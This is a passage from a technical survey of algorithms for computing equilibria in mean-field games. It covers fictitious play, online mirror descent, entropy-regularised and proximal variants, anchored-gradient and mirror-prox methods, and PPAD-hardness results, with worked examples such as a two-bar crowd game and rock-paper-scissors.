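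Hadikhanloo and Silva's proof shows what the jumps cost. For actual rounds they derive almost the same inequality as in continuous time, with an error term:

$$\phi_{k+1} - \phi_k \le -\frac{\phi_k}{k+1} + \frac{\varepsilon_k}{k}.$$

Multiplying the inequality by $k+1$ and summing over rounds shows that $\phi_k$ is at most $\phi_1/k$ plus about twice the average of the errors $|\varepsilon_1|, \dots, |\varepsilon_{k-1}|$. So exploitability goes to zero if the errors do. The errors depend on how much the best response changes from one round to the next. These changes shrink as the fictitious-play average moves less, provided the best response is unique and varies continuously. If the best response can jump abruptly, $\varepsilon_k$ need not shrink, and the inequality no longer proves convergence.

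The two-bar game avoids this problem because it has a potential. Rock-paper-scissors has neither a potential nor unique best responses, but Robinson's 1951 theorem covers it, since a crowd that responds to its own past behaves like two players of a zero-sum game with identical histories. Neither argument applies to monotone games in general. Perrin and colleagues conjectured that the discrete algorithm is slower for these games, with exploitability of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ rounds, although in their experiments with exact computation it fell at close to $1/k$.

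## Online mirror descent: the algorithm and its convergence proofs

Online mirror descent avoids computing the full best response that fictitious play needs in every round. In the games its main theorem covers, the current policy itself converges to equilibrium, whereas in fictitious play only the average over rounds does so in general.

Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin introduced mirror descent in the 1970s as a generalisation of gradient descent. Suppose we want to adjust a list of probabilities to maximise some function. Adding the gradient to them can make some negative, so mirror descent adds each gradient to a separate list of scores and converts the scores into valid probabilities. The "online" version allows the function to change at every step, as it does in a game, where each player's rewards shift as the others change their strategies.

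Hadikhanloo (2017), in *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games*, adapted the method to games with a continuum of players. In his main application, each player chooses a whole path through space, without random noise, to minimise a cost that depends on the crowd. In round $n$ she computes the gradient of her cost at her current path, subtracts $1/n$ times this gradient from a running total, and moves to the permitted path closest to that total. He proved that the crowd's distribution converges to the unique equilibrium if the game is monotone, best responses are unique and each player's cost is convex in her own path. The convexity condition rules out many models of crowd avoidance, because a cost that peaks where the crowd is thickest and falls off on both sides is not convex in position.

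### The algorithm

Perolat and colleagues developed a version for games with finitely many states and actions, where players can randomise and no such convexity is needed. It keeps a running total $y_n(x,a)$ for every time, state and action. All totals start at zero, which makes the first policy uniform. Round $k$ then has four steps:

1. Compute the flow $\mu^{\pi^k}$ of the current policy $\pi^k$ with the forward equation.
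2. Compute the Q-function $Q^k$ of the current policy against that flow, using the backward equation with an average over actions.
3. Add it to the totals with step size $\alpha$: $\;y^{k+1}_n(x,a) = y^k_n(x,a) + \alpha\,Q^k_n(x,a)$.
4. Take the softmax of the totals as the next policy:

$$\pi^{k+1}_n(a|x) = \frac{\exp\big(y^{k+1}_n(x,a)\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(y^{k+1}_n(x,b)\big)}.$$

Since the exponential turns sums into products, each round multiplies the probability of an action by $\exp(\alpha Q^k_n(x,a))$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

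The softmax comes from a more general rule for turning scores into probabilities,

$$\Gamma(y) = \arg\max_{p}\Big[\sum_a p(a)\,y(a) - h(p)\Big],$$

where $p$ ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. The function $h$ is the regulariser. Without it, the maximum would put all the probability on the action with the highest score, and a tiny change in the scores could flip the whole crowd from one action to another. A strongly convex regulariser, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, prevents such jumps. The usual choice is negative entropy, $h(p) = \sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely. At the maximum, the derivative $y(a) - \log p(a) - 1$ must be the same for every action, so $p(a)$ is proportional to $\exp(y(a))$.

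Perolat and colleagues allow other regularisers, provided they are also steep, meaning that their slope becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. With a steep regulariser, every action keeps a positive probability. Half the sum of squared probabilities is strongly convex but not steep. If two actions have scores of 1 and 0, it already gives the first a probability of one and the second a probability of zero.

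Guo and Laurière describe online mirror descent as a modification of policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates the current policy and then switches to the actions with the highest Q-values. The two-bar game has only one decision, so policy iteration is the same as fixed-point iteration there and sends the crowd back and forth forever. Mirror descent changes the policy gradually because it uses the sum of all past Q-functions.

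The sum also removes the bias that keeps a fixed-temperature softmax away from the two-bar equilibrium. In mirror descent, equal payoffs add the same amount to both totals, so the difference between the totals doesn't change, and neither does the policy, whatever its probabilities are. Equivalently, after $k$ rounds the policy is a softmax of the average past Q-function with temperature $1/(\alpha k)$, which falls towards zero.

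In a tabular setting with a known model, evaluating a policy instead of computing a best response saves little time, because averaging over actions in a backward sweep takes about as long as maximizing over them. It helps more when players learn from samples, because evaluating a given policy is usually easier than finding the best one. Mirror descent also needs about half the memory, since it stores one table of summed Q-values and one flow, while fictitious play stores the latest best response, the average policy and a flow for each. With neural networks, however, summing Q-functions is awkward, so researchers avoid it with a reformulation called the Munchausen form.

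### The two bars with mirror descent

In the two-bar game, bar A pays $1.4 - 2p$ more than bar B when a share $p$ of the crowd is at A. Each round adds $\alpha$ times this gap to A's lead in the running totals. Starting from an even split with $\alpha = 1$, the method gives:

| Round | Share at bar A | Payoff gap | A's lead after the round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
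| 2 | 0.599 | 0.203 | 0.603 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.107 | 0.710 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.059 | 0.769 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.033 | 0.803 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.691 | 0.019 | 0.822 | 0.006 |

The share approaches 0.7 from below without overshooting, and A's lead approaches $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.847$.

If $p$ exceeds its equilibrium value by a small amount $e$, the payoff gap is $-2e$, so A's lead changes by $-2\alpha e$. The slope of the softmax at $p = 0.7$ is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so the new error is about $(1 - 0.42\alpha)\,e$. With $\alpha = 1$, each round removes about 42% of the error, so convergence is geometric, whereas the error of fictitious play in this game shrinks only like $1/k$.

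If $\alpha$ is above about 4.8, the factor $1 - 0.42\alpha$ is below $-1$ and the errors grow. With $\alpha = 6$, the crowd ends up alternating between about 46% and 94% at bar A. The right step size depends on the scale of the rewards, and doubling all payoffs would halve the limit on $\alpha$.

### Why it converges in continuous time

As with fictitious play, the main proof is for a continuous learning time $t$. The totals grow at the rate

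$$\frac{d}{dt}y_n(x,a) = Q_n(x,a),$$

where $Q$ is the Q-function of the current policy $\pi$ against its own flow, and $\pi = \Gamma(y)$ at all times. Perolat and colleagues assume that transitions do not depend on the crowd.

Their proof tracks a measure of how far the current policy is from an equilibrium policy $\hat\pi$. In each state they use the Bregman divergence, $D_h(p,q) = h(p) - h(q) - \langle\nabla h(q), p - q\rangle$, which is the gap at $p$ between $h$ and its linear approximation at $q$. With negative entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence familiar from statistics. They weight each state by the share of people who visit it in equilibrium. With $\hat\mu = \mu^{\hat\pi}$ for the equilibrium flow, the total is

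$$H = \sum_n\sum_x \hat\mu_n(x)\sum_a \hat\pi_n(a|x)\,\log\frac{\hat\pi_n(a|x)}{\pi_n(a|x)}.$$

$H$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ agrees with $\hat\pi$ in every state that people visit in equilibrium.

To see how $H$ changes, write $V_n(x)$ for the average of $Q_n(x,a)$ over the current policy. In the softmax, the logarithm of an action's probability rises at the rate $Q_n(x,a) - V_n(x)$, so an action gains probability if it does better than the policy's average. Hence

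$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \sum_n\sum_x \hat\mu_n(x)\Big[V_n(x) - \sum_a\hat\pi_n(a|x)\,Q_n(x,a)\Big].$$

By the backward equation, each Q-value is an immediate reward plus the expected value of $V$ at the next state. If we average over the states and actions of the equilibrium crowd, the next states are distributed as $\hat\mu_{n+1}$. The future part of each time step therefore cancels the $V$ term of the following step. Only the value at the start and the immediate rewards remain:

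$$\frac{dH}{dt} = J(\pi;\mu^{\pi}) - J(\hat\pi;\mu^{\pi}).$$

So $H$ decreases at a rate equal to the extra reward a single player would get from using the equilibrium policy against the current crowd. The cancellation depends on the assumption about transitions. In an epidemic model, the equilibrium crowd would move with one set of infection probabilities and the current Q-function would use another, so the terms would not cancel.

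It remains to show that the equilibrium policy really does do better against the current crowd. Adding and subtracting rewards against the equilibrium crowd splits the right-hand side into $\Delta J + \mathcal{M}$, with

$$\Delta J = J(\pi;\hat\mu) - J(\hat\pi;\hat\mu),$$

$$\mathcal{M} = J(\pi;\mu^{\pi}) + J(\hat\pi;\hat\mu) - J(\pi;\hat\mu) - J(\hat\pi;\mu^{\pi}).$$

The first term cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ is a best response to its own flow. The second, which also appears in the uniqueness argument for strictly monotone games, cannot be positive in a monotone game. In the two-bar game, both bars give a reward of 0.3 at equilibrium, so $\Delta J$ is zero for every policy and the convergence comes entirely from the crowd effect, $\mathcal{M} = -2(p - 0.7)^2$.

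To conclude that the policy reaches equilibrium, Perolat and colleagues need a strictness condition, which requires $\mathcal{M}$ to be negative for any two policies that generate different flows and zero for any two that generate the same flow. If $H$ stops falling, both $\mathcal{M}$ and $\Delta J$ are zero. Since $\mathcal{M} = 0$, the current policy generates the equilibrium flow. Since $\Delta J = 0$, it also earns as much against that flow as the equilibrium policy does, so it is an equilibrium too. The policy therefore converges to the set of equilibria, which all generate the same flow but can differ, for example, in states that nobody visits.

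If the reward splits into $\bar r(x,a) + g(x,\mu)$, strict monotonicity in the sense of Lasry and Lions is enough for this condition, but plain monotonicity is not. In rock-paper-scissors, every action has reward 0 at the even split, so $\Delta J$ is zero. $\mathcal{M}$ is also zero, so $H$ never changes. A population that starts away from the even split cycles around it forever, although the average in fictitious play converges in this game.

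In the herding game, $\mathcal{M}$ is positive. If $\hat\pi$ is the even split, $H$ grows at the rate $2(p - 0.5)^2$, and a crowd with slightly more people at bar A ends up entirely at bar A. But the algorithm usually starts from the uniform policy, where $p = 0.5$ and both bars give the same reward. Mirror descent then stays at this equilibrium, even though the smallest disturbance would drive it away.

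The proof does not establish how fast exploitability falls, which Perolat and colleagues leave as an open question. In fictitious play, exploitability itself falls at a rate tied to its current size, but in mirror descent the quantity that falls is $H$, which can fall very slowly even when it is not yet close to zero. Suppose an empty bar B pays 0 instead of 0.6. Then at equilibrium everyone is at bar A and both bars pay 0. As people leave bar B, the payoff gap that drives them out shrinks too, so the share remaining there falls only like $1/(2t)$. The geometric convergence in the original game therefore does not hold for all strictly monotone games. The theorem also does not cover the discrete algorithm, which Guo and Laurière note requires a separate analysis with conditions on the step sizes.

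### Several populations and common noise

The proof extends to games with several populations if each has its own totals and policy. The quantities $H$, $\Delta J$ and $\mathcal{M}$ then become sums over populations, and the strictness condition applies to the summed $\mathcal{M}$.

This allows conflict between populations. Suppose foxes gain from being where hens are, and hens lose exactly as much from being where foxes are. When we compare two distributions of both populations, the change in the foxes' rewards contributes a term proportional to the change in foxes times the change in hens. The hens contribute the same term with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. If each population also dislikes crowding among its own members, the whole game is strictly monotone. Perolat and colleagues describe their monotonicity condition as the first for multi-population games, and their algorithm as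 the first for such games with a proof of convergence.

Online mirror descent handles common noise the same way fictitious play does, by keeping separate totals for each possible history of shocks. The Q-function then also averages over the next shock.

### Regret without monotonicity

Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, study what mirror descent achieves in games that are not monotone. They measure its success by regret, which compares a player who follows the learned policies with one who uses a single fixed policy throughout. Both face the same history of crowds. If $\pi_s$ is the policy at learning time $s$, the regret up to time $t$ is

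$$R(t) = \max_{\pi'}\int_0^t\Big[J(\pi';\mu^{\pi_s}) - J(\pi_s;\mu^{\pi_s})\Big]ds.$$

Muller and colleagues prove that the average regret $R(t)/t$ of continuous-time mirror descent is $O(1/t)$. The reason is already contained in the calculation above. The formula for $dH/dt$, before the split into two terms, did not use the fact that $\hat\pi$ was an equilibrium. It holds for any fixed policy $\pi'$, provided that we measure the divergence from $\pi'$ and weight states by how often $\pi'$ visits them. Integrating it shows that the regret against $\pi'$ is the starting divergence minus the final one. The final divergence cannot be negative, and from a uniform start the initial one is at most $\log|A|$ per time step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Therefore

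$$\frac{R(t)}{t} \le \frac{(T+1)\log|A|}{t}.$$

The theorem is stated for games in general, including those where the crowd affects transitions. But the proof keeps the weights on states fixed throughout learning, which is justified only if the crowd does not affect transitions. Otherwise, the states that $\pi'$ visits would change with the crowd.

Vanishing average regret leads to a weaker equilibrium than Nash's. A mediator could pick a random moment from the learning process and have everyone use the policy from that moment. The players know how the mediator chooses but not which moment comes up. This arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by committing to a fixed policy of her own before the draw. The expected gain from such a commitment equals the average regret, so the arrangement approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria as the average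 regret goes to zero.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a coarse correlated equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the mediator picks one of the three actions at random and tells the whole crowd to play it. Everyone ties and receives 0. A player who commits to any one action in advance wins, loses or ties with equal probability, so she also averages 0. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. But if she hears "rock" before deciding, she knows that everyone else is playing rock and can gain 1 by playing paper. Each of the three policies therefore has an exploitability of 1. The arrangement is also not a correlated equilibrium, which is a stricter condition because players hear their own recommendation before deciding whether to follow it.

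In a monotone game, low regret does say something about Nash equilibrium, but only for the average flow. Because $\mathcal{M}$ is never positive for any pair of policies,

$$J(\pi';\mu^{\pi'}) - J(\pi_s;\mu^{\pi'}) \le J(\pi';\mu^{\pi_s}) - J(\pi_s;\mu^{\pi_s}).$$

The right-hand side, averaged over learning time, is at most the average regret. In the limit, the average policy therefore earns at least as much against the crowd of any $\pi'$ as $\pi'$ itself does. If rewards are continuous, applying this to policies $\pi'$ close to the average policy shows that the average policy is an equilibrium in the limit. In rock-paper-scissors, the crowd keeps circling but its average approaches the even split. The individual policies have no such guarantee, and Muller and colleagues point out that they have no bound on exploitability even in monotone games.

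Without monotonicity, the average flow need not be an equilibrium either. Rewards need not be linear in the distribution, so the reward against the average crowd can differ from the average of the rewards against each crowd. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the average regret of ordinary fictitious play vanishes in mean-field games. Muller and colleagues therefore introduce joint fictitious play, in which each best response maximises the average reward against all past crowds instead of the reward against the average crowd. In continuous time, its average regret is also $O(1/t)$ without monotonicity.

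In another experiment, mirror descent ran on a non-monotone version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. The policy cycled without converging, though its history formed an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

Coarse correlated equilibria can include actions that are always worse than some alternative. Mirror descent eliminates such actions if the disadvantage never shrinks to zero. If one action's Q-value is always at least $\varepsilon$ below another's, its running total falls behind by at least $\varepsilon t$, and with the softmax its probability is at most $e^{-\varepsilon t}$ times the other's when both start equal. In another test game, the payoff of B is the share of people choosing B, and the payoff of A is the combined share choosing A or C. Action C has the same payoff as A, minus 0.05 times the share choosing B. As the share choosing B falls to zero, so does the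 penalty on C, and mirror descent ends with some people still choosing C.

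## Discrete steps, rates and hardness: what is proved about runnable algorithms

The main convergence proofs for fictitious play and online mirror descent assume continuous time, but a program takes discrete steps, which can change the outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, continuous-time mirror descent circles the even split between the three moves forever at a constant distance, while the discrete version moves further away with every round.

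Let $p_k(a)$ be the share of the crowd choosing action $a$ in round $k$, $Q_k(a)$ the payoff of that action, and $H_k$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the even split from $p_k$. One round multiplies each share by $\exp(\alpha Q_k(a))$ and rescales. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so

$$H_{k+1} - H_k = \log \sum_a p_k(a)\,e^{\alpha Q_k(a)}.$$

The crowd's average payoff against itself is also zero. Since the exponential function is convex, the sum is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all three payoffs are equal, which happens only at the even split. From any other starting point, $H$ rises in every round. If half the crowd plays rock and a quarter plays each of the others, paper earns 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. With $\alpha = 1$, the next crowd is 49.2% rock, 31.6% paper and 19.2% scissors. $H$ rises from 0.057 to 0.072, and exploitability from 0.25 to 0.30.

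In continuous time the crowd follows a closed curve. A finite step moves along the tangent and lands outside the curve. Each round adds at most $\alpha^2/2$ to $H$, so smaller steps slow this outward drift, but they never reverse it. The average over $K$ rounds, however, has exploitability at most $c/(\alpha K) + \alpha/2$, where $c$ depends on the starting point. Steps of order $1/\sqrt K$ therefore give exploitability of order at most $1/\sqrt K$.

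The two-bar game doesn't have this problem because it is strictly monotone, and the crowd effect pulls $p$ back faster than small steps push it out. Rock-paper-scissors is only monotone, which is called "weakly monotone" in much of the recent literature. Most work on runnable algorithms since 2024 has been about this harder case.

### Adding an entropy penalty

One remedy is entropy regularisation, which charges a player for departing from a reference policy $\sigma$. Against a fixed flow $\mu$ she maximises

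$$J(\pi;\mu) - \lambda D(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $D(\pi,\sigma)$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\sigma$ in the states she visits, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\sigma$ is uniform, this amounts to a bonus for randomising. The best response is then unique. It gives each action a probability proportional to $\sigma_n(a|x)\exp(Q_n(x,a)/\lambda)$, where $Q$ includes future penalties, so a small change in the crowd causes only a small change in the response.

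Mirror descent needs only a small modification:

$$\pi^{k+1}_n(a|x) \propto \sigma_n(a|x)^{\lambda\alpha}\;\pi^k_n(a|x)^{1-\lambda\alpha}\;\exp\big(\alpha Q^k_n(x,a)\big).$$

Each round shrinks the old scores slightly towards those of the reference. Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, prove that this is enough for convergence in a monotone game whose rewards vary at a bounded rate with the crowd (Lipschitz continuity) and whose transitions do not depend on it. If $\alpha$ is small enough, each round multiplies the divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most $1 - \lambda\alpha/2$, so the last iterate converges exponentially over discrete rounds. Earlier guarantees for penalised monotone games were polynomial.

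In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference and $\lambda = 0.1$, small deviations from the even split die out if $\alpha$ is below about 0.58. Above that, the outward drift is again strong enough to make them grow.

### How far the penalty moves the equilibrium

The penalised equilibrium is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. The size of the error follows directly from the definition. Let $\varpi$ be the penalised equilibrium. Against its own flow, no policy $\pi'$ does better once penalties are included, so

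$$J(\pi';\mu^{\varpi}) - J(\varpi;\mu^{\varpi}) \le \lambda\big(D(\pi',\sigma) - D(\varpi,\sigma)\big) \le \lambda\,(T+1)\log|A|$$

for a uniform reference. Exploitability is therefore at most proportional to $\lambda$, and this argument needs neither monotonicity nor fixed transitions. The two bars involve a single choice between two options, so for $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is 0.069. The actual exploitability, as calculated earlier, is 0.023. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the equilibrium is at 0.696 and its exploitability is 0.0025.

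Letting $\lambda$ go to zero thus removes the bias. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for large finite populations, without a rate. A smaller $\lambda$ slows convergence, however. A guaranteed exploitability of $\varepsilon$ requires $\lambda$ of order $\varepsilon$, and in cyclic games like rock-paper-scissors the largest stable step shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$. Each round then removes only a fraction of order $\varepsilon^2$ of the remaining error, so although convergence to the penalised equilibrium is exponential, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the original one can still take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

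The alternative is to keep $\lambda$ fixed and re-centre the penalty by repeatedly solving the penalised game and making the solution the new reference. An equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the game penalised around itself, because a player who keeps to the reference incurs no penalty, so the bias can vanish even though $\lambda$ stays fixed. In the two-bar game with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a uniform first reference, the successive solutions are 0.666, 0.694 and 0.699.

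Isobe and colleagues study this scheme as a proximal-point method. If $\sigma^k$ is the current reference, the next one satisfies

$$\sigma^{k+1}_n(a|x) \propto \sigma^k_n(a|x)\exp\big(Q^{k+1}_n(x,a)/\lambda\big).$$

This looks like mirror descent with step size $1/\lambda$, except that the Q-function belongs to the new policy and crowd (and includes future penalties). In rock-paper-scissors that reverses the spiral: $H$ now falls in every round, by exactly $D(\sigma^{k+1},\sigma^k)$. For any monotone game with equilibrium policy $\hat\pi$ and flow $\hat\mu$,

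$$\lambda(H_{k+1} - H_k) \le \big[J(\sigma^{k+1};\hat\mu) - J(\hat\pi;\hat\mu)\big] - \lambda D(\sigma^{k+1},\sigma^k),$$

and neither part of the right-hand side can be positive. Isobe and colleagues state that the last iterate converges to the set of equilibria, with no rate.

Their 2024 proof has a gap, however. It discards the second part and argues that the first, the reward lost against the equilibrium crowd, bounds the distance from equilibrium. The first part only bounds the distance from the set of best responses to that crowd, which can be much larger than the set of equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every policy earns 0 against an even split, so the first part is always zero and all the progress comes from the second. The second part is enough on its own if some equilibrium visits every state and plays every action there. The falling $H$ then keeps all probabilities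 away from zero, the steps must shrink to zero, and any policy that the proximal step leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. Equilibria that never use some actions need a further argument.

Each proximal step also requires the exact equilibrium of a penalised game. In practice, Isobe and colleagues approximate this equilibrium with a fixed number of regularised mirror-descent steps before re-centring. Exploitability kept falling when they tried this on the beach-bar game, but they only conjecture a convergence rate for the combined method.

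### Why interesting finite games are not contractive

Long before these results, researchers used entropy penalties to make plain fixed-point iteration work. Many early convergence proofs had assumed that the best-response map $\Gamma$ is a contraction. Cui and Koeppl show that if the rule for choosing a best response only selects from a finite set of policies, as it does when it takes the first optimal action or splits ties evenly, then $\Gamma$ is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous. Under such a rule, $\Gamma$ can therefore be a contraction only if it is constant.

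This is because the flow produced by the response can take only finitely many values. As we move gradually between two flows that lead to different responses, the flow produced must jump at some point, so an arbitrarily small change in the crowd produces a change of fixed size. The theorem does not imply that the iteration diverges. In the herding game, the iteration is not a contraction but still reaches an equilibrium from almost every starting point.

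With a softmax response the jump disappears, and Cui and Koeppl prove that the iteration is a contraction if the temperature exceeds

$$\frac{|A|(|A|-1)}{2}\,K_Q K_\Psi\Big(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}\Big)^2.$$

Here $K_Q$ measures how sharply Q-values react to the crowd, $K_\Psi$ measures how sharply the crowd reacts to the policy, and $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest probabilities in the reference policy. For the two bars with a uniform reference, the temperature threshold is 1, which is cautious because the undamped iteration converges above 0.5. A temperature high enough for contraction can also leave a rather poor equilibrium. At temperature 1 the fixed point is $p \approx 0.566$, with an exploitability of 0.116, compared with 0.2 for splitting the crowd in half.

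Re-centring doesn't combine well with this theorem either, because as the reference approaches a policy that rarely uses some action, $\sigma_{\min}$ goes to zero and the required temperature grows without limit. The result of Isobe and colleagues relies on monotonicity and small steps instead, so it holds for any positive $\lambda$.

### Two methods that need no penalty

Two methods from 2026 target the original equilibrium directly. Both describe the crowd by its occupation measure, the state-and-action shares $d_n(x,a)$ from the Frank–Wolfe argument. When transitions are fixed, the possible occupation measures form a convex set. An equilibrium is a point in this set from which no feasible move increases reward, if rewards are held at their values for that point. Monotonicity then becomes a standard condition from optimisation theory.

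Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, use a gradient method with an anchor:

$$d^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big[(1-\beta_k)\,d^k + \beta_k\,d^0 + \alpha_k\,r(\mu^k)\Big].$$

Here $r(\mu^k)$ lists the reward for every time, state and action, and the projection returns the nearest feasible occupation measure. The step size $\alpha_k$ falls like $1/\sqrt k$ and the anchor weight $\beta_k$ like $1/k$. Without the anchor, the crowd in rock-paper-scissors would spiral outward as before. The outward push per round is of order $\alpha_k^2$, or $1/k$. The anchor's inward pull is of the same order, but the prescribed constants make it stronger. The anchor also pulls the crowd towards its starting point. The two forces balance at a distance of order $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ from equilibrium, which gives the rate of $1/\sqrt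 k$.

The last iterate converges even if there are several equilibria, and it approaches the one whose occupation measure is closest to the start. Aydın and colleagues measure progress by the "tangential residual", the length of what remains of the reward vector after removing as much as possible of the part that points out of the feasible set. Multiplying this by the greatest possible distance between two occupation measures bounds exploitability, so after $K$ rounds

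$$\mathcal{E} \le \frac{50\,\gamma\,(T+1)\,|X|\,|A|\,L_r}{\sqrt{K-1+\gamma}},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states, $L_r$ limits how sharply rewards react to the crowd, and $\gamma \ge 2$ is a constant in the step sizes.

The constant is very large. For a pedestrian model with 100 cells, five actions and 20 time steps, $L_r = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the bound is $10^6/\sqrt K$, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 takes about $10^{14}$ rounds. Each round also solves a quadratic program with 10,000 variables, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of variables. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the theorem gives little indication of whether it is practical.

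Aydın and colleagues also show that their method cannot converge faster than $1/\sqrt K$ in general. Their example is a crowd choosing between two places that each get worse as they fill up. Mirror descent converges geometrically in this game, so the slow rate comes from the anchor rather than the game. They describe the algorithm as the first for discrete-time games with an explicit rate that needs neither a penalty nor a unique equilibrium. That is plausible for monotone games in general, though the Frank–Wolfe argument already gives fictitious play a rate in games with a concave potential.

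*Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) gives the other method. The algorithm takes a trial step to predict where the crowd will go, then takes the real step from the same starting point, using the payoffs at the predicted point. This predictor–corrector step approximates the proximal step without solving for it. Near the even split in rock-paper-scissors, with $\alpha = 1$, an ordinary mirror-descent step multiplies the squared distance to the even split by 4/3, a predictor–corrector step by 7/9, and an exact proximal step by 3/4.

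In the full algorithm, players move in continuous time but the computation proceeds in ordinary rounds. It keeps an occupation measure and a trial value function. Each half of a round has two updates:

1. Shift mass, by an exponential factor, towards the states and actions that look cheap under the trial value function.
2. Correct the value function in proportion to how badly the occupation measure violates the forward equation.

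Neither update requires computing a best response or even evaluating a policy, but as a result the occupation measures need not match any population that could actually occur. For games with finitely many states and actions, Bayraktar and colleagues therefore average the measures, compute action probabilities from the average, and recompute the flow from those probabilities.

After $K$ rounds, the corrected average $\bar\pi$ satisfies $J(\pi';\mu^{\pi'}) - J(\bar\pi;\mu^{\pi'}) \le C/K$ for every policy $\pi'$. This compares the two policies against the crowd of $\pi'$, while the exploitability $\mathcal{E}$ of $\bar\pi$ uses the crowd of $\bar\pi$. To bound $\mathcal{E}$, let $\pi'$ be the policy of a crowd in which a small share $s$ has switched from $\bar\pi$ to a best response. The switch changes the crowd only by order $s$, so the left-hand side is at least $s(\mathcal{E} - C's)$. Choosing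 $s$ of order $1/\sqrt K$ then bounds $\mathcal{E}$ by a quantity of order $1/\sqrt K$. The theorems apply to this average, not to the last iterate. The method uses entropy only to measure the length of a step, so the entropy does not bias the result.

| Method | Structure needed | What it finds | Proved rate | Last iterate converges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised mirror descent (Isobe and colleagues) | monotone, fixed transitions | penalised equilibrium | exponential | yes |
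| Exact proximal point (Isobe and colleagues) | monotone, fixed transitions | equilibrium | none | yes, subject to the gap above |
| Anchored gradient (Aydın and colleagues) | monotone, fixed transitions | equilibrium | $1/\sqrt K$ | yes |
| Mirror-prox (Bayraktar and colleagues) | monotone, fixed transitions | equilibrium | $1/\sqrt K$ | average only |
| Softmax fixed-point iteration (Cui and Koeppl) | high temperature | biased fixed point | exponential | yes |

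All five also assume that rewards are Lipschitz continuous in the population distribution. None of the proofs covers errors from sampling or neural networks.

### What no efficient algorithm can do

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, give strong reasons to think that no efficient algorithm works without such structure. They show that several versions of the problem are complete for the complexity class PPAD. This class contains search problems in which a solution always exists, for much the same reason that a continuous map has a fixed point, but may be hard to find. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete, and decades of work have not produced a polynomial-time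 method for it.

Their first result concerns stationary games whose transitions depend on the crowd. Even for a given policy, finding a distribution that the policy leaves approximately unchanged is PPAD-complete. The proof turns a circuit into a game with one state per gate, where the share of the crowd in each state encodes the value at that gate. A stable distribution therefore gives gate values that solve the circuit.

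The second result concerns finite-horizon games with fixed transitions and only two time steps. If rewards can be any Lipschitz function built from arithmetic, maxima and minima, finding a policy with exploitability below $\varepsilon/|X|$ is PPAD-complete for some constant $\varepsilon$. These games lack only monotonicity or some other structure that would make the problem easier.

Computing an equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when rewards are linear in the distribution, but only if the required accuracy $\varepsilon$ is part of the input. An algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$ therefore remains possible. Yardim and colleagues prove hardness by embedding any two-player game in a mean-field game. Half the crowd starts in the role of each player, and each member's chosen strategy earns its average payoff against the other half.

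Unless P = PPAD, these theorems rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that works on every game in the class. They do not show that any particular game is hard, and the herding game, which has linear rewards and is not monotone, is trivial. The theorems do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, so they still stand after its refutation. OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

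### Crowd-seeking rewards and crowd-dependent transitions

When people prefer crowded places, the best remaining guarantees rely on the game having a potential. Fictitious play in a potential game still approaches equilibria under the conditions of Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo, though which equilibria it approaches may depend on the starting point. Mirror descent's regret bound also still holds, so it still yields a coarse correlated equilibrium. Isobe and colleagues also list a guarantee specific to herding, for a method by Zeng and colleagues (2024) that learns a policy and a value function together and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations.

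A high temperature works here too, but it can exclude most of the equilibria. In the herding game with two bars, softmax iteration above temperature 0.5 has a single fixed point, the even split. This is a true equilibrium, but no fixed point corresponds to the other two, in which everybody gathers at one bar.

Fewer of these results hold when transitions depend on the crowd, as in an epidemic. The possible occupation measures no longer form a fixed convex set, and the cancellations used in the monotone proofs fail. Cui and Koeppl's contraction theorem still applies, as does the bound on the bias. They also tested re-centring in an epidemic model, using exact computation. It reached an exploitability of about 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best temperature with a fixed uniform reference, but they have no proof that it converges. Yardim and colleagues mention another method, based on direct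 optimisation, that converges for differentiable games if it starts close enough to a solution.

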